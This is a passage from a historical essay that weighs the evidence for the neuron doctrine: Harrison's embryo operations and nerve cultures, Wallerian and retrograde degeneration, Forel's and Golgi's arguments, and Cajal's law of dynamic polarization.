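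The argument for self-regeneration had depended on there being no route by which fibres could grow into the outer stump. Finding a hidden route did not prove that every fibre there had arrived by it, but supporters of self-regeneration now had to produce a stump that regenerated when nothing could have grown in. Evidence against self-regeneration also came from more than one stain. Purpura, a pupil of Golgi, reached the same conclusion as Cajal with silver chromate, and Krassin in St Petersburg reached it with methylene blue. The findings of Perroncito and Purpura carry particular weight because their teacher, Golgi, opposed the neuron doctrine and had no interest in helping Cajal.

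Regeneration, however, is only indirect evidence of how axons form in the embryo, because an adult axon might be able to sprout even if a chain of cells had originally built it.

### Removing one kind of cell at a time

Harrison thought describing more normal embryos was futile, since careful observers had looked at the same structures and disagreed. Either the nerve cells in the spinal cord or the sheath cells along the route of a young nerve could have formed its fibres, so he decided to remove each in turn and see whether fibres still formed.

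Harrison used frog embryos about 2.7 mm long, in which the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord has just closed and no nerve fibres are visible. The ganglion crest, a strip of tissue along the top of the tube, was the most likely source of the sheath cells. It also produces the sensory nerve cells, which lie in clusters, or ganglia, beside the cord. He cut off the upper half of the tube together with the crest and left the lower half, which contains the future motor cells. To limit regrowth, he joined the embryos in pairs, wound to wound, and let them heal together. He examined them six to eight days later.

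The embryos had no spinal ganglia and no sensory nerves in the trunk, but their motor nerves followed the normal course from the spinal cord to the far edge of the belly muscles. Where the operation had been exact, Harrison found no sheath cells anywhere along these nerves. Where he did find a few, he also found small groups of ganglion cells, a sign that he had left some of the crest behind. Harrison (1906), in *Further experiments on the development of peripheral nerves*, reports the same result in two American species of frog. Cajal had thought that sheath cells probably came from the mesoderm, the embryo's middle layer, but in these frogs they came from the crest.

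Motor fibres can therefore form without sheath cells. Harrison saw that sheath cells might still make some of the fibres in a normal embryo, so he did the reverse operation to test whether they could build motor fibres without the motor cells. He lifted the upper half of the tube like a flap, cut out the lower half, which contained the motor cells, and let the flap heal back into place.

He counted each side of an embryo as one case, and there were ten:

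- In seven, the belly wall contained sensory nerves but no motor nerves.
- In two, it also contained motor nerves, in one segment of the body in the first case and two in the second. Harrison had removed the motor cells less completely in these embryos.
- In one, it contained neither kind, which he put down to poor healing.

This result is less secure than that of the first operation. There were only ten cases, the operation left a scar in the path of the nerves, and even the sensory nerves were often stunted, so the missing fibres could have had another cause. Harrison wrote in 1906 that he needed more cases to establish the conclusion. Two years later he presented it without that reservation, and cited further experiments in which nerves quickly degenerated after he removed their ganglia. The two operations still support each other, because motor fibres grew from nerve cells without sheath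 cells but did not form when the motor cells were missing, even where sheath cells lay very close to the spot from which the missing branches normally arise.

Harrison could not repeat the test on sensory nerves, because the crest produces both their nerve cells and their sheath cells, so he relied on normal animals for these. Some large sensory cells in the spinal cord of young fish and frogs send out fibres that have no sheath cells, and certain tail nerves in newt larvae briefly lack them. He also used a case published in 1907 by Dohrn, a leading chain theorist. In dogfish, one of the nerves to the eye muscles receives its sheath cells from a neighbouring nerve. Dohrn found an embryo in which the neighbouring nerve had failed to develop, and the eye-muscle nerve had formed without a chain, as bare fibres all the way from the brain to the muscle.

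### Fibres in unfamiliar surroundings

None of this refuted Hensen, whose bridges need no sheath cells. To test Hensen's theory, Harrison first removed the whole spinal cord from the trunk before any nerves had formed, and no nerves developed there afterwards. This result fit the outgrowth theory but was not decisive, because Hensen's supporters accepted that a bridge might need the influence of a nerve cell to turn into a fibre.

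A better test kept the nerve cells and changed the route. When Harrison cut out the spinal cord behind the brain, the gap filled with mesenchyme, a loose embryonic tissue unlike the cord. If the long fibres that normally run from the brain into the cord arise from bridges within the cord, they should not have appeared. Instead, thick bundles grew from the brain into the mesenchyme. Harrison followed some for nine or ten body segments, until they faded out without reaching any target. Since they connected to nothing, they could not have been selected through use from a larger set of bridges.

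He also transplanted small pieces of embryonic cord under the belly skin of embryos whose own cord he had removed. Nerves grew out of the transplants in directions that matched no normal nerve. In one embryo a thread of bare fibres nearly 2 mm long ran from a few displaced ganglion cells across the body cavity. In 1906 Harrison thought it quite impossible that ready-made bridges could have existed along this path. By 1908 he was less sure, because the walls of the cavity had probably still been touching when he made the transplant. The fibres might have crossed before the cavity opened around them.

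The German anatomist Hermann Braus had meanwhile obtained a result that seemed to favour Hensen. He raised tadpoles without a nervous system and grafted their limb buds onto normal tadpoles. The buds grew into limbs without nerves, whereas limbs from normal donors acquired a full set. Braus concluded that the limb must supply something from which the nerves form, and that this had perished in the nerveless donors. When Harrison repeated the experiment in 1906 with wood frogs and toads, limbs from both kinds of donor usually acquired normal nerves. Braus's finding was therefore not general, and Harrison's result counted against Hensen, because unused bridges in a nerveless tadpole should have wasted away long before the transplant.

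Harrison conceded part of Hensen's case. Some nerves form their connection while the nerve cell and its target lie almost side by side, and grow long only because the two later move apart. His best example was the nerve of the lateral line, a row of sense organs that runs along a tadpole's body. At first its fibres have to cross less than the width of a cell. The developing sense organs then migrate from the head to the tip of the tail and draw the nerve out behind them. This partly solves the puzzle that had made Hensen's theory attractive, without requiring the cells to be continuous from the beginning.

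### Nerve tissue in a drop of lymph

In all these experiments the fibres had grown through living tissue, so Held could still argue that they had used its bridges. Harrison needed to see whether a fibre would grow where there was no other living tissue.

He first tried and failed to keep pieces of embryonic nerve tissue alive in salt solutions. He suspected that a growing fibre needs something solid to grow along, so he switched to frog lymph, a clear body fluid that clots into a mesh of fine protein threads. These threads might support a fibre as Held's bridges were supposed to, but they were not alive and could not turn into nerve.

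Harrison described the method in *Observations on the living developing nerve fiber* (1907). He cut pieces of the neural tube from frog embryos about 3 mm long, at a stage when the tube consists of rounded cells with no fibres. He put each piece in a drop of fresh lymph on a cover slip, turned the slip over a hollowed slide so that the drop hung from it, and sealed the edge with paraffin. The tissue usually survived for about a week, and sometimes for nearly four. He could look at the same piece under high magnification day after day.

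Within two or three days, fibres extended from many of the pieces into the clot. They were 1.5 to 3 micrometres thick and up to 0.2 mm long. Each ended in a swelling with fine filaments, which changed shape so fast that Harrison had trouble drawing it. The fibre lengthened as its end moved. One fibre grew almost 20 micrometres in 25 minutes, and another grew just over 25 micrometres in 50 minutes. No cultured fibre reached a millimetre, but at these speeds one would do so in roughly 21 to 33 hours, fast enough to supply the trunk of a small tadpole within days.

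The moving tips looked just like those at the ends of young nerves in sections of normal frog embryos, and closely resembled the growth cones Cajal had drawn from dead chicks. Harrison regarded them as positive proof of the hypothesis Cajal and Lenhossék had based on stained tissue. Unlike Cajal and Lenhossék, he had seen the fibres alive and without silver, so the Golgi stain could not have produced them, and he did not have to infer movement from a series of dead embryos.

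A lymph clot could form strands of protein that look like nerve fibres. Harrison checked for this by culturing other tissues under the same conditions. Pieces of embryonic muscle, skin, yolk and notochord (the stiff rod beneath the spinal cord) produced no such fibres, although many of their cells moved. The muscle cells developed their normal stripes and often twitched when a piece of spinal cord was still attached, so the tissue was evidently healthy.

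The preparations were too delicate to preserve whole, so Harrison instead cut a length of spinal cord out of living embryos and filled the gap with a cylinder of clotted blood or lymph, which healed into place. Two to four days later he preserved the embryos and found that bare fibres had grown from the brain and the front part of the cord into the clot.

Fibres formed in the cultures without bridges, which refuted Hensen's theory as a general account of nerve development and Held's claim that a fibre can grow only inside a bridge. The cultures did not show that fibres never use bridges in the living embryo, where the surroundings are different. But since fibres could grow without bridges, the only remaining reason to believe in them was the appearance of Held's slices, which Cajal interpreted differently.

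It also mattered for the neuron doctrine whether each fibre came from a single cell. Most of Harrison's fibres emerged from a mass of tissue in which he could not identify the cell of origin, but he could trace a smaller number to individual cells. One cell had come loose from a piece of spinal cord and was putting out a clear process that changed shape as he watched. Several more fibres came from individual cells in tissue from the gill region, which gives rise to some of the nerves of the head. These few observations are the most direct evidence for claim 1 that anyone obtained before the electron microscope.

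Harrison published the full account in 1910. He separated two steps in the development of a nerve fibre. The cell first stretches out a thread of its own substance, and the neurofibrils then form inside that thread. He also knew that the lymph clots he used as a medium were neither firm nor uniform, and that one frog supplied enough lymph for only one or two preparations, which ruled out large series of controls.

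The limited evidence from mammals agreed with the evidence from frogs. *The Growth and Histogenesis of the Cerebrospinal Nerves in Mammals*, a study from Johns Hopkins, where Harrison had done his experiments, found that nearly all nerves outside the brain and spinal cord begin as bare processes growing out of cells. The study used mainly pig embryos, with some from humans, guinea pigs and mice. Like His's work, it relied on a series of dead embryos.

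### Golgi's objection

In his Nobel lecture of December 1906, a few months before Harrison reported the first cultures, Golgi did not defend the chain theory. He accepted Perroncito's finding that regenerated fibres come from existing fibres connected to their cells, and he considered the reports that a nerve cell arises from several embryonic cells hardly conclusive. But he refused to count the failure of these theories as support for the neuron doctrine.

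He first objected that the evidence for independent neuroblasts came from ordinary dyes, whereas his own black stain revealed surprisingly complex structures in the chick from the fourth day of incubation. A better method might therefore reveal connections between neuroblasts that His had missed. This was a fair criticism of His's evidence, but it is weak against Harrison's loose cell, which formed its process after it had separated from the others.

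Golgi also argued that a central origin for nerve fibres did not prove that each fibre grew from a single cell. He held that fibres inside the brain and spinal cord were connected through their side branches, so a regenerating fibre might belong to the network as much as to any one cell. This was a good reply in 1906 to Cajal's work on cut nerves, which had traced new fibres back to old fibres but not to single cell bodies. Harrison answered it within two years with his work on isolated cells, at least for the first growth of a fibre in the embryo.

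Golgi's remaining argument was that cells which begin separately need not stay separate, and no experiment on growth could rule this out. Harrison's cultured fibres ended in a clot, with no other nerve cell to meet. In his embryos he traced nerves as far as the muscles, but his light microscope could not have distinguished contact from fusion. In 1908 he claimed only that his experiments had secured the "embryological basis" of the neuron concept.

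His experiments changed what defenders of the network had to claim. Hensen's theory needed no further explanation for continuity, because it held that the cells had never fully separated. But if every axon starts as the free outgrowth of one cell, a continuous network can form only if the growing tips later fuse with the cells they reach. There would have to be a vast number of these fusions, so an anatomist should be able to see some of the sites before and after fusion. Held claimed to have seen such fusions as animals matured. Cajal looked for them with several stains and could not find any as clear as the free endings.

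## Degeneration that stops where a cell ends

If growing fibres fused with the cells they reached, an injury to one adult nerve cell might well spread into its neighbours. Anatomists could look for this without seeing the junction between the cells. They cut a nerve, waited, and noted which parts of the nervous system had broken down and which had survived.

### Waller and the frog's tongue

The best-known experiment of this kind predates Golgi's stain by more than twenty years. In *Experiments on the Section of the Glossopharyngeal and Hypoglossal Nerves* (1850), Waller used the frog's tongue, which is transparent enough that single nerve fibres can be followed under the microscope. Two pairs of nerves supply the tongue. The glossopharyngeal nerves come from the brain and run mainly to the papillae, the small bumps on the tongue's surface. The hypoglossal nerves come from the top of the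 spinal cord and work the muscles.

When Waller cut both glossopharyngeal nerves, the frogs died, often on the fifth day in summer and after twenty days or more in winter. He therefore cut only one. The frog then survived, and the other half of its tongue gave him a healthy nerve for comparison. In the papillae on the injured side he saw the following changes:

| Time after the cut | State of the fibres |
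|---|---|
| First two or three days | No visible change |
| Third to fourth day | Contents slightly cloudy and no longer filling the tube |
| Fifth to sixth day | Contents curdled into separate particles, on average about 3.6 micrometres across |
| Seventh to ninth day | Particles further apart and partly absorbed, tubes broken near their ends |
| Tenth day onwards | Particles turning into clumps of fine granules |
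| About the twentieth day | Only dark granules left, in rows like beads |

Waller could still find the granules more than five months later in nerves that had not rejoined. The hypoglossal nerve broke down in much the same way, starting on the fifth day. He also ruled out ordinary decay as the cause. A day after a frog's death, the healthy fibres had swollen to nearly twice their normal size, while the damaged ones had hardly changed.

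The other nerves of the tongue remained intact. A few fibres of ordinary sensation broke down, but they belonged to the nerve he had cut. Degeneration followed particular fibres to their ends and spared others in the same organ.

Before Waller, Hermann Nasse had described the breakdown of a cut nerve in 1839, and Günther and Schön had described it in 1840. Barbara reports that Waller cited them only because William Sharpey, who reviewed the paper for the Royal Society, required it. Several other anatomists had looked and found no change. Waller's advance was to follow the breakdown day by day into the finest branches.

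Garrison and colleagues call this paper the starting point of the neuron theory, but Waller did not mention nerve cells in it. He wrote of fibres cut off from "the brain or spinal marrow" and attributed their breakdown to a few days of inactivity. He did not describe the stump still attached to the brain. The connection with cells came from his next experiments, on the roots of the spinal nerves.

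### Which connection keeps a fibre alive

Each spinal nerve joins the cord by two roots. The front root contains motor fibres, whose cell bodies lie inside the cord. The back root contains sensory fibres, whose cell bodies lie in a ganglion just outside the cord. Each sensory cell has one branch that runs out to the body and another that runs into the cord, so an experimenter can cut either branch.

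| Place of the cut | What breaks down | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Front root | Motor fibres from the cut to the muscles | The stump attached to the cord |
| Back root, between ganglion and cord | The stump attached to the cord | The ganglion and its fibres to the body |
| Sensory nerve, beyond the ganglion | Sensory fibres from the cut outwards | The ganglion and its fibres into the cord |

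After the cut between ganglion and cord, the piece still attached to the cord dies, so a fibre does not depend on the brain or spinal cord itself to survive. The cut beyond the ganglion is evidence against inactivity as the cause of degeneration. The back root survives without any impulses from the skin. The outer piece breaks down, although a touch could still excite its endings in the skin.

In all three cases, the surviving piece is the one attached to a cell body. According to Barbara, Waller concluded that the cells of the ganglion nourish the sensory fibres and the motor cells of the cord nourish the motor fibres. Anatomists came to call the breakdown of the severed part Wallerian degeneration. The explanation has held up well. A nerve cell transports molecules from its cell body along its axon, and an axon cut off from this supply degenerates, as *Historical trends in neuroanatomical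 tract-tracing techniques* (Kobayashi, Matsui and Nishii, 2025) describes.

Most of what Waller saw breaking down was myelin, so the axon inside it might have survived, as Schiff, Philippeaux and Vulpian believed. Ranvier replied that a single cross-section of the outer stump, taken between the fourth and tenth day, would have shown that the axons were gone. He also persuaded Vulpian, who had mistaken the stained insides of empty sheaths for the remains of axons.

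Ranvier also found that the nuclei of the sheath cells multiply after the cut. This is hard to reconcile with the chain theory, in which each sheath cell makes its own stretch of the fibre, because the stretch dies while the cell that supposedly made it thrives. A chain theorist could answer that each stretch depends on a supply passed down from the centre, but then the fibre would still depend on the distant nerve cell.

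### Gudden's method and Forel's conclusion

Waller had shown that a fibre dies without its cell body. The German psychiatrist Bernhard von Gudden studied the opposite effect, called retrograde change, in which a cell body is damaged after losing its axon. He removed a nerve or part of the brain from a very young animal, let the animal grow, and then examined its brain for areas that had wasted. Cells waste much more markedly in young animals than in adults. After removing the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, Gudden found that the thalamus, a mass of grey matter deep inside, had shrunk severely. Constantin von Monakow later confirmed under the microscope that its nerve cells had wasted.

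The Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel worked as Gudden's assistant in Munich before taking charge of the Burghölzli asylum in Zurich. There he used the method to find the cells that give rise to the nerves of the head. *Auguste Forel on Ants and Neurology* (Parent, 2003) reproduces his drawings of the brainstems of two guinea pigs, one normal and one in which he had cut the facial nerve, which moves the muscles of the face. In the injured animal, the cluster of cells that gives rise to the nerve had lost many of its cell bodies, but the surrounding tissue was unharmed.

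Forel thought that damage in a continuous network should have spread to the neighbouring cells. In an 1887 paper he proposed that every supposed network consists of the processes of single cells, whose branches "closely intertwine but never really anastomose", meaning they never fuse. He suggested, as an assumption rather than an observation, that optic nerve fibres pass signals to cells deeper in the brain through close contact alone. Muscle offered a precedent, since a nerve fibre can make a muscle contract without fusing with it. Wilhelm His had published a similar conclusion, based on embryos, about two months earlier.

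### How much Forel owed to Golgi

Cutting a nerve does not show what the tips of its cells' branches look like, so Forel needed other evidence for his statement that they never fuse. According to Parent, he combined his degeneration experiments with observations on tissue stained by Golgi's method. In the same passage, he also borrowed Golgi's term "type II cells" for cells whose axons branch close to the cell body.

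Golgi also noted this debt in his Nobel lecture, where he mentioned Forel's view that nerve transmission does not require continuity and pointed out that Forel had put it forward "after my work". Golgi said he had already adopted the same idea. The two men used the same stain and agreed that transmission does not require continuity, but they disagreed about whether the axon branches formed a network.

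Forel's paper combines two lines of evidence, and only one is independent of the Golgi stain. The wasted cells of the facial nerve are evidence from degeneration, which doesn't depend on the stain. The evidence against fusion comes from the stain, which could miss very fine bridges between cells, as it could in Cajal's work. The paper therefore gives independent support to the view that a fibre and its cell body belong together, but adds little independent support for the view that cells touch without fusing.

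### Better stains for damage

By 1900 anatomists had two further ways to check how far an injury spreads, one for the axon and one for the cell body.

Carl Weigert's stain colours healthy myelin, so a degenerated bundle of fibres appears as a pale gap. If only a few fibres have died among many healthy ones, an observer may see no gap. Vittorio Marchi and Giovanni Algeri found a way to stain the debris using osmium tetroxide, which turns fragments of broken-down myelin black. Observers could then see black specks on a clear background, and could find them sooner after an injury than a gap in a Weigert stain.

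*Progress in Medicine* (1899), a column in the London weekly *The Hospital*, summarised a review by the physician Lewellys Barker. Marchi's method had confirmed that the breakdown after an injury does not extend beyond the injured neurons.

The method misses the region that was in dispute. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that it cannot show fibres without myelin, and that many axons lose their myelin just before they divide into their final branches. The black specks therefore stop before the end of the axon. Marchi's stain could still show whether the damage had continued into the next cell, if that cell also had a myelinated axon. If that axon contained no debris, it had not broken down. But the stain could not show where the breakdown had stopped in the unmyelinated stretch between the myelinated parts of the two axons. Stains that coloured the fine endings of dying axons came only in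 the mid-twentieth century.

Franz Nissl, a German psychiatrist who later opposed the neuron doctrine, developed a stain that let researchers check the cell body. It colours clumps of material inside the cell body. When the axon is cut, the cell body swells, the clumps fade and the nucleus moves towards the edge. *Progress in Medicine* (1900), another column in the same weekly, reported lectures by the neurologist Frederick Mott, who said these changes begin almost immediately after the cut. The cell recovers if the axon grows back and degenerates if it cannot.

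Nissl's stain made retrograde change visible much earlier than the wasting that Gudden had looked for. It also linked the dendrites to the axon. Barker noted that damage to any part of an axon changed the cell's other processes as well as its body. Anatomists used the stain to find the origin of unfamiliar bundles of fibres. Mott gave the example of a descending bundle in the spinal cord, which they traced to Deiters' nucleus, a group of large cells in the brainstem.

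*Diseases of the Nervous System* (1896) noted that the Belgian anatomist Constant Vanlair had reported no change in the structure of the spinal cord after one-sided section, which contradicted the earlier observers. Such a result need not mean that fibre and cell are separate. Kobayashi and colleagues confirm that some cells show no visible change after losing an axon, and suggest that intact side branches of the same axon may sustain them. So although a changed cell body is good evidence that the cut fibre belonged to it, the absence of change does not rule out a connection.

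### The motor tract as an example

Voluntary movement depends on two sets of nerve cells connected in sequence. The first set has cell bodies in the cerebral cortex and axons that run down into the spinal cord in a bundle called the pyramidal tract. The second set is the motor cells in the cord, whose axons run out to the muscles.

When a stroke destroys the part of the cortex where the pyramidal tract begins, the tract's axons lose their cell bodies and break down, as Waller's rule predicts. Alfred Hoche used Marchi's stain to trace the black debris down through the brainstem in patients with this kind of damage. The breakdown stops in the grey matter of the spinal cord, where the tract's axons end close to the motor cells. The motor cells' dendrites do not break down. Yet a motor cell's axon also breaks down when an injury separates it from its own cell body.

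The British neurologist William Gowers discussed this example in *The Neuron and Disease* (1897), an address at a London hospital. Earlier physicians had believed that the fibres of the tract were continuous with the motor cells, and could not see why degeneration should stop there. Gowers said the new anatomy had cleared up this mystery "at once". If the fibres only touch the motor cells, degeneration stops there because each fibre's own cell ends at that point.

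Gowers concluded from the Golgi stain, not from degeneration, that nerve cells are separate. He then used this to explain why degeneration stops where a cell ends, which physicians already knew. A theory deserves some credit for explaining an old puzzle it was not designed to solve. But the explanation confirms contact between separate cells only to the extent that a continuous network would have led physicians to expect something else, and Gowers did not examine what a network might allow.

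Gowers's other examples vary in strength. In tabes, a late form of syphilis, damage appears both in the sensory fibres on their way to the spinal cord and in a bundle at the back of the cord. Gowers pointed out that both sets of fibres belong to cells in the ganglia of the back roots, so a poison that attacks one kind of cell would explain the damage in both places. This supports the view that a cell and its distant fibres form a unit.

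His account of paralysis agitans, now called Parkinson's disease, is much weaker. Gowers explained why the pyramidal tract does not degenerate in this disease by supposing that old age damages the dendrites of the cortical cells but spares their axons. Pathologists later traced the disease mainly to the loss of cells in the midbrain. His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a nerve cell lives and dies as a unit. If the doctrine could explain both the degeneration of a whole cell and the degeneration of only part of one, its success with any single disease was not strong evidence.

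### Golgi's objection to Waller's law

Golgi rejected this line of argument in 1906. He held that degeneration after an injury reflects a general effect on larger or smaller regions of the nervous system, and he questioned the grounds for applying Waller's law to single cells.

The idea of territories does not fit the frog's tongue, where healthy and dying fibres supplied the same half of the organ, though Golgi could have answered that his network lay in the grey matter and not in the tongue. The evidence inside the brain was less clear-cut. The cells of the facial nerve form a compact cluster, so when Forel found the cluster wasted, the damage could have followed the boundaries of either a set of cells or a small territory. The spinal roots are harder for Golgi to explain. Cuts a short distance apart, on either side of one ganglion, destroy different branches of the same cells and leave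 the cell bodies alive. A general effect on the surrounding territory does not explain why the result depends on which side of the cell bodies the cut is made.

Golgi's better objection was that Waller's law, even if correct, is no evidence against close connections between nerve cells through his network. He gave no example, but suppose a continuous fibre joins two cell bodies, A and B, and each nourishes only the part nearest to it. If someone cuts the fibre close to A, the stretch beyond the cut that A had nourished dies, and the stretch nourished by B survives. Degeneration then stops partway along a continuous fibre, and an anatomist who takes the stopping point for the end of a cell will be wrong.

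Whether this happens depends on what can pass through the join:

- If nourishment passes freely from B, the severed stretch should survive, or at least last longest at the end nearest to B.
- If nourishment cannot pass, the severed stretch dies right up to the join, exactly as it would if A and B were separate cells.

The evidence counts against nourishment passing freely between nerve cells. After damage to the cortex, the pyramidal tract degenerates as far as the motor cells, even though these are alive and close by. Gowers thought that in lateral sclerosis, a disease of the same tract, decay begins where the fibres end in the grey matter of the cord, furthest from their own cell bodies. Mott described the same tendency in other slow diseases of nerve cells. If the motor cells could nourish those ends across a join, the ends should fail last.

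Degeneration that stops where a cell ends does not rule out a join that carries impulses but not nourishment. Degeneration would be just as likely to stop at such a join as between separate cells, so the halt does not favor either explanation. Defenders of the network still had to explain why shared living substance would carry the impulse but not whatever keeps a fibre alive. This required an extra assumption that nobody had independent evidence for, but it was not absurd when no one knew what the impulse or the nourishment consisted of.

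Golgi could also have avoided the assumption, since he had accepted that impulses might cross between fibres by contact. That version of his network theory is consistent with Waller's law, but it no longer conflicts with claim 4.

### Damage that crosses to the next cell

Degeneration does not always stop where one cell meets another. In the review summarised by *Progress in Medicine* (1899), Barker acknowledged that it may spread from one set of neurons to another after a very long time. Damage can also travel backwards. Kobayashi and colleagues note that some cells with apparently intact axons degenerate when the cells they send signals to are wasting after injury.

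Critics could have used this as evidence for continuity. Supporters of the neuron doctrine replied at the time that the change in the second set of neurons is different in kind and much slower. A severed axon disintegrates within days or weeks, and the body absorbs the remains. In the second set, the fibres become thinner but do not break up.

The difference in kind is less helpful than it looks. Mott pointed out that cutting an axon harms the whole cell, but only the severed part of the axon degenerates. The cell body and the stump attached to it change less severely and may recover. If complete disintegration marked the limits of a unit, the unit would be the severed piece alone. Anatomists included the cell body in the unit because of its retrograde change, so they could not exclude the next cell merely because its change was also milder than disintegration.

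The difference in timing is a better answer. Nissl's stain shows a reaction in the injured cell almost at once, whereas Barker wrote that degeneration spread to a second set of neurons only after a very long time. Disuse is also a plausible cause of this slow shrinkage, and it does not require the cells to be continuous. A cell falls out of use when it no longer receives signals or no longer has anywhere to send them, and disuse alone can make nervous tissue waste. Mott cited William Dickinson's finding that nerves gradually shrink after a limb is amputated. Waller had wrongly blamed inactivity for the rapid breakdown of cut fibres, but it could explain the slow change in uncut cells.

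This reply requires a qualification to claim 3, that a nerve cell lives and dies as a unit. A severed part cannot survive without the cell body, and the cell body reacts to losing it, but the cell also depends to some extent on its neighbours. With that qualification, degeneration supports claim 3 better than any other method of the period did. Later practice supports it too. Kobayashi and colleagues credit stains for degenerating myelin and axons with establishing most of the major pathways in classical neuroanatomy textbooks. Such maps would have been hard to draw if damage regularly spread through one cell after another.

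The same experiments support claim 1, that a fibre and its cell body are one cell, because injury to either affects the other over distances far greater than the width of the cell body. They do not show how many embryonic cells formed that cell, which is the subject of claim 2.

Degeneration only weakly supports claim 4, that nerve cells meet by contact. It makes it unlikely that nourishment passes freely from one nerve cell to the next, but it doesn't show whether a fine bridge joins them. Forel had to rely on Golgi's stain to deny that one did.

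## Direction of conduction inferred from anatomy

Cutting a nerve showed which cell body a fibre belonged to, but not which way impulses normally run along it. In a memoir passage quoted by DeFelipe, Cajal asked whether an impulse spreads through a nerve cell in all directions, like sound or light, or always runs one way, like water in a watermill. Around 1891 he and Arthur van Gehuchten answered with the law of dynamic polarization, which held that impulses run only from the dendrites and cell body out along the axon. If so, an anatomist could tell their direction from the shape of the cell.

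Until then most anatomists had thought that dendrites nourished the cell. They knew that the axon of a spinal motor cell conducts outwards, but they did not agree on the direction of conduction in other cells. Berlucchi (1999), in *Some aspects of the history of the law of dynamic polarization*, credits the American psychologist William James with an earlier "law of forward direction", by which impulses pass from sensory to motor cells and never back. James's law was about chains of cells, and Van Gehuchten and Cajal applied the idea to each cell and tied the direction to a visible difference between its branches.

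In *Physiologic Inferences from the Morphology and Connectivity of Neurons*, a chapter of his textbook, Ramón y Cajal recalled that in 1889 he was sure that dendrites receive impulses in the olfactory bulb and in the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. He was still unsure whether conduction elsewhere was one-way or could run in either direction. He presented the general rule in Valencia in 1891.

### Pathways with a known starting point

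Nobody could watch an impulse cross the brain, but in a sense organ the stimulus enters at one end, so the direction of travel is not in doubt. Barberis (2018), in *Cajal's Law of Dynamic Polarization*, reconstructs the argument from the sense of smell:

1. An odour acts on cells in the lining of the nose. Each has a dendrite at the surface and a thin axon that runs to the olfactory bulb, at the front of the brain.
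2. The axon ends in a glomerulus, a small round tangle of fibres. The large mitral cells of the bulb each send a dendrite into a glomerulus, while their cell bodies lie deeper.
3. The axons of the mitral cells leave the bulb and run further into the brain.

The impulse must therefore enter the mitral cell through its dendrite and leave through its axon. In both kinds of cell, the dendrites point towards the source of the stimulus and the axon points away from it.

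The retina has the same arrangement with one more step. Rods and cones respond to light and pass the impulse to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. For impulses travelling in the other direction, Cajal used the motor pathway from the cerebral cortex through the spinal cord, where the end point is certain because a muscle contracts. This pathway rules out the idea that dendrites simply point towards the outside of the body, since the motor cell's dendrites receive impulses from the brain and its axon points outwards.

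The step inside the glomerulus depends on the mitral cell having no other route into it. Golgi thought a nervous net within the glomerulus provided one. Ramón y Cajal replied that the anatomists Kölliker and Blanes had failed to confirm the net, and that Blanes had devoted a whole investigation to the question.

### Extending the rule by analogy

Most of the brain has no such obvious entrance or exit. In the 1891 paper, Cajal argued that if dendrites always receive and axons always deliver wherever the direction is known, then "by analogy" they do so everywhere. He applied this to the cerebral cortex of lizards, where pyramidal cells send a thick dendrite up to the outermost layer. Many fibres from other cells also branch in that layer, so Cajal inferred that impulses enter the pyramidal cells there and leave by their axons.

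Cajal could then use the rule to put arrows on his drawings. In the cerebellum, the arrows run from the mossy fibres to the granule cells, along the granule cells' axons to the dendrites of the Purkinje cells, and out along the Purkinje axons. *Epilog*, an essay on Cajal's school, notes that the direction of flow was fairly obvious in the retina and olfactory bulb but "certainly not that obvious" in the cerebellum. Cajal had almost no independent check on the direction there, and he admitted in his Nobel lecture that he did not know which cells the mossy fibres came from or where the Purkinje axons ended. The arrows in the cerebellum were predictions from the rule, so they could not also count as evidence for it.

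Even in the retina, the stimulus establishes the direction of conduction only for the route from the eye to the brain. Cajal's diagram of the bird's visual system also shows fibres that start from cells in the brain and end in the retina, with arrows pointing towards the eye. He inferred their direction from their anatomy.

Few cases were known compared with the variety of cells in the brain, but they included two senses and a motor pathway, and were all consistent. They were a reasonable basis for a working rule but a poor one for a law without exceptions. The first exceptions came from cells that anatomists already knew well.

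### The sensory ganglion cell

A sensory ganglion cell has a single stem that divides like a T into two branches, one running out to the body and the other into the spinal cord. Signals from touch start at the skin, so the outer branch must conduct inwards, towards the cell. Yet it is long and has a myelin sheath, as many axons do.

Van Gehuchten and Cajal classed the outer branch as a dendrite. The editors of the English translation of Cajal's chapter comment that this rested only on the direction of conduction. If so, the argument is circular, because a sensory fibre classed as a dendrite for conducting inwards cannot break the rule that dendrites conduct inwards. Golgi rejected the classification in 1906 because it required anatomists to dismiss the myelin sheath as a secondary detail, needed only because the process is long.

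Cajal had some evidence that didn't depend on the direction of conduction. Triarhou (2014), in *Axons emanating from dendrites*, describes how these cells begin in the embryo with two processes, one at each end, and acquire their single stem later. In some fish they keep the two processes for life. In this form they resemble the bipolar cells of the nose, whose outer process receives the stimulus. The comparison makes it reasonable to treat the outer branch as the receiving end, but the difficulty remains that a process can look like an axon and conduct like a dendrite.

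The stem raised a separate problem because, under the 1891 rule, an impulse from the skin had to travel up it to the cell body and then back down it to reach the cord. Van Gehuchten proposed that the stem contains two parallel bundles of fibrils, one for each direction. The Italian neurologist Ernesto Lugaro supported this with tissue hardened in potassium dichromate, in which the fibrils of the two branches seemed to turn up the stem rather than run directly from one branch to the other.

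Cajal instead revised the rule in 1897, proposing that the dendrites and cell body conduct towards the axon, wherever the axon begins, and that the impulse passes through the cell body only if the cell body lies in between. He called this axipetal polarization. Under this rule, the impulse in the ganglion cell could run straight across the top of the T, from the outer branch to the inner one.

Ramón y Cajal used several stains to answer Lugaro. With methylene blue and a lens of numerical aperture 1.40, among the best then available, he saw granular blue material continuing from one branch into the other, but no double bundle. In embryos stained with reduced silver nitrate, he often saw a bridge of neurofibrils between the branches. He also objected that Lugaro's fibrils might be clots produced by the dichromate, and that nobody knew whether fibrils carried the impulse. The last objection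 was fair, but it weakened his own evidence from the neurofibril bridge as much as Lugaro's evidence from the bundles. Golgi reported that the fibres at the same junction ran towards the cell body, with no direct path visible.

Experiments were more helpful than these images. In 1897 Albrecht Bethe separated the axons of certain motor nerves in the shore crab from their cell bodies. The reflexes continued almost unchanged at first, then weakened over some days and disappeared. Bethe concluded that the cell body keeps the fibres alive but that impulses need not pass through it. Cajal welcomed the result as confirmation and pointed out that Bethe had not known of Cajal's work. Recordings from 1965, cited in the English edition of Cajal's chapter, confirmed his shortcut in the ganglion cell itself. The impulse reached the cell body, when it did so at all, considerably later than it reached the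 far end of the inner branch.

### Axons that grow from dendrites

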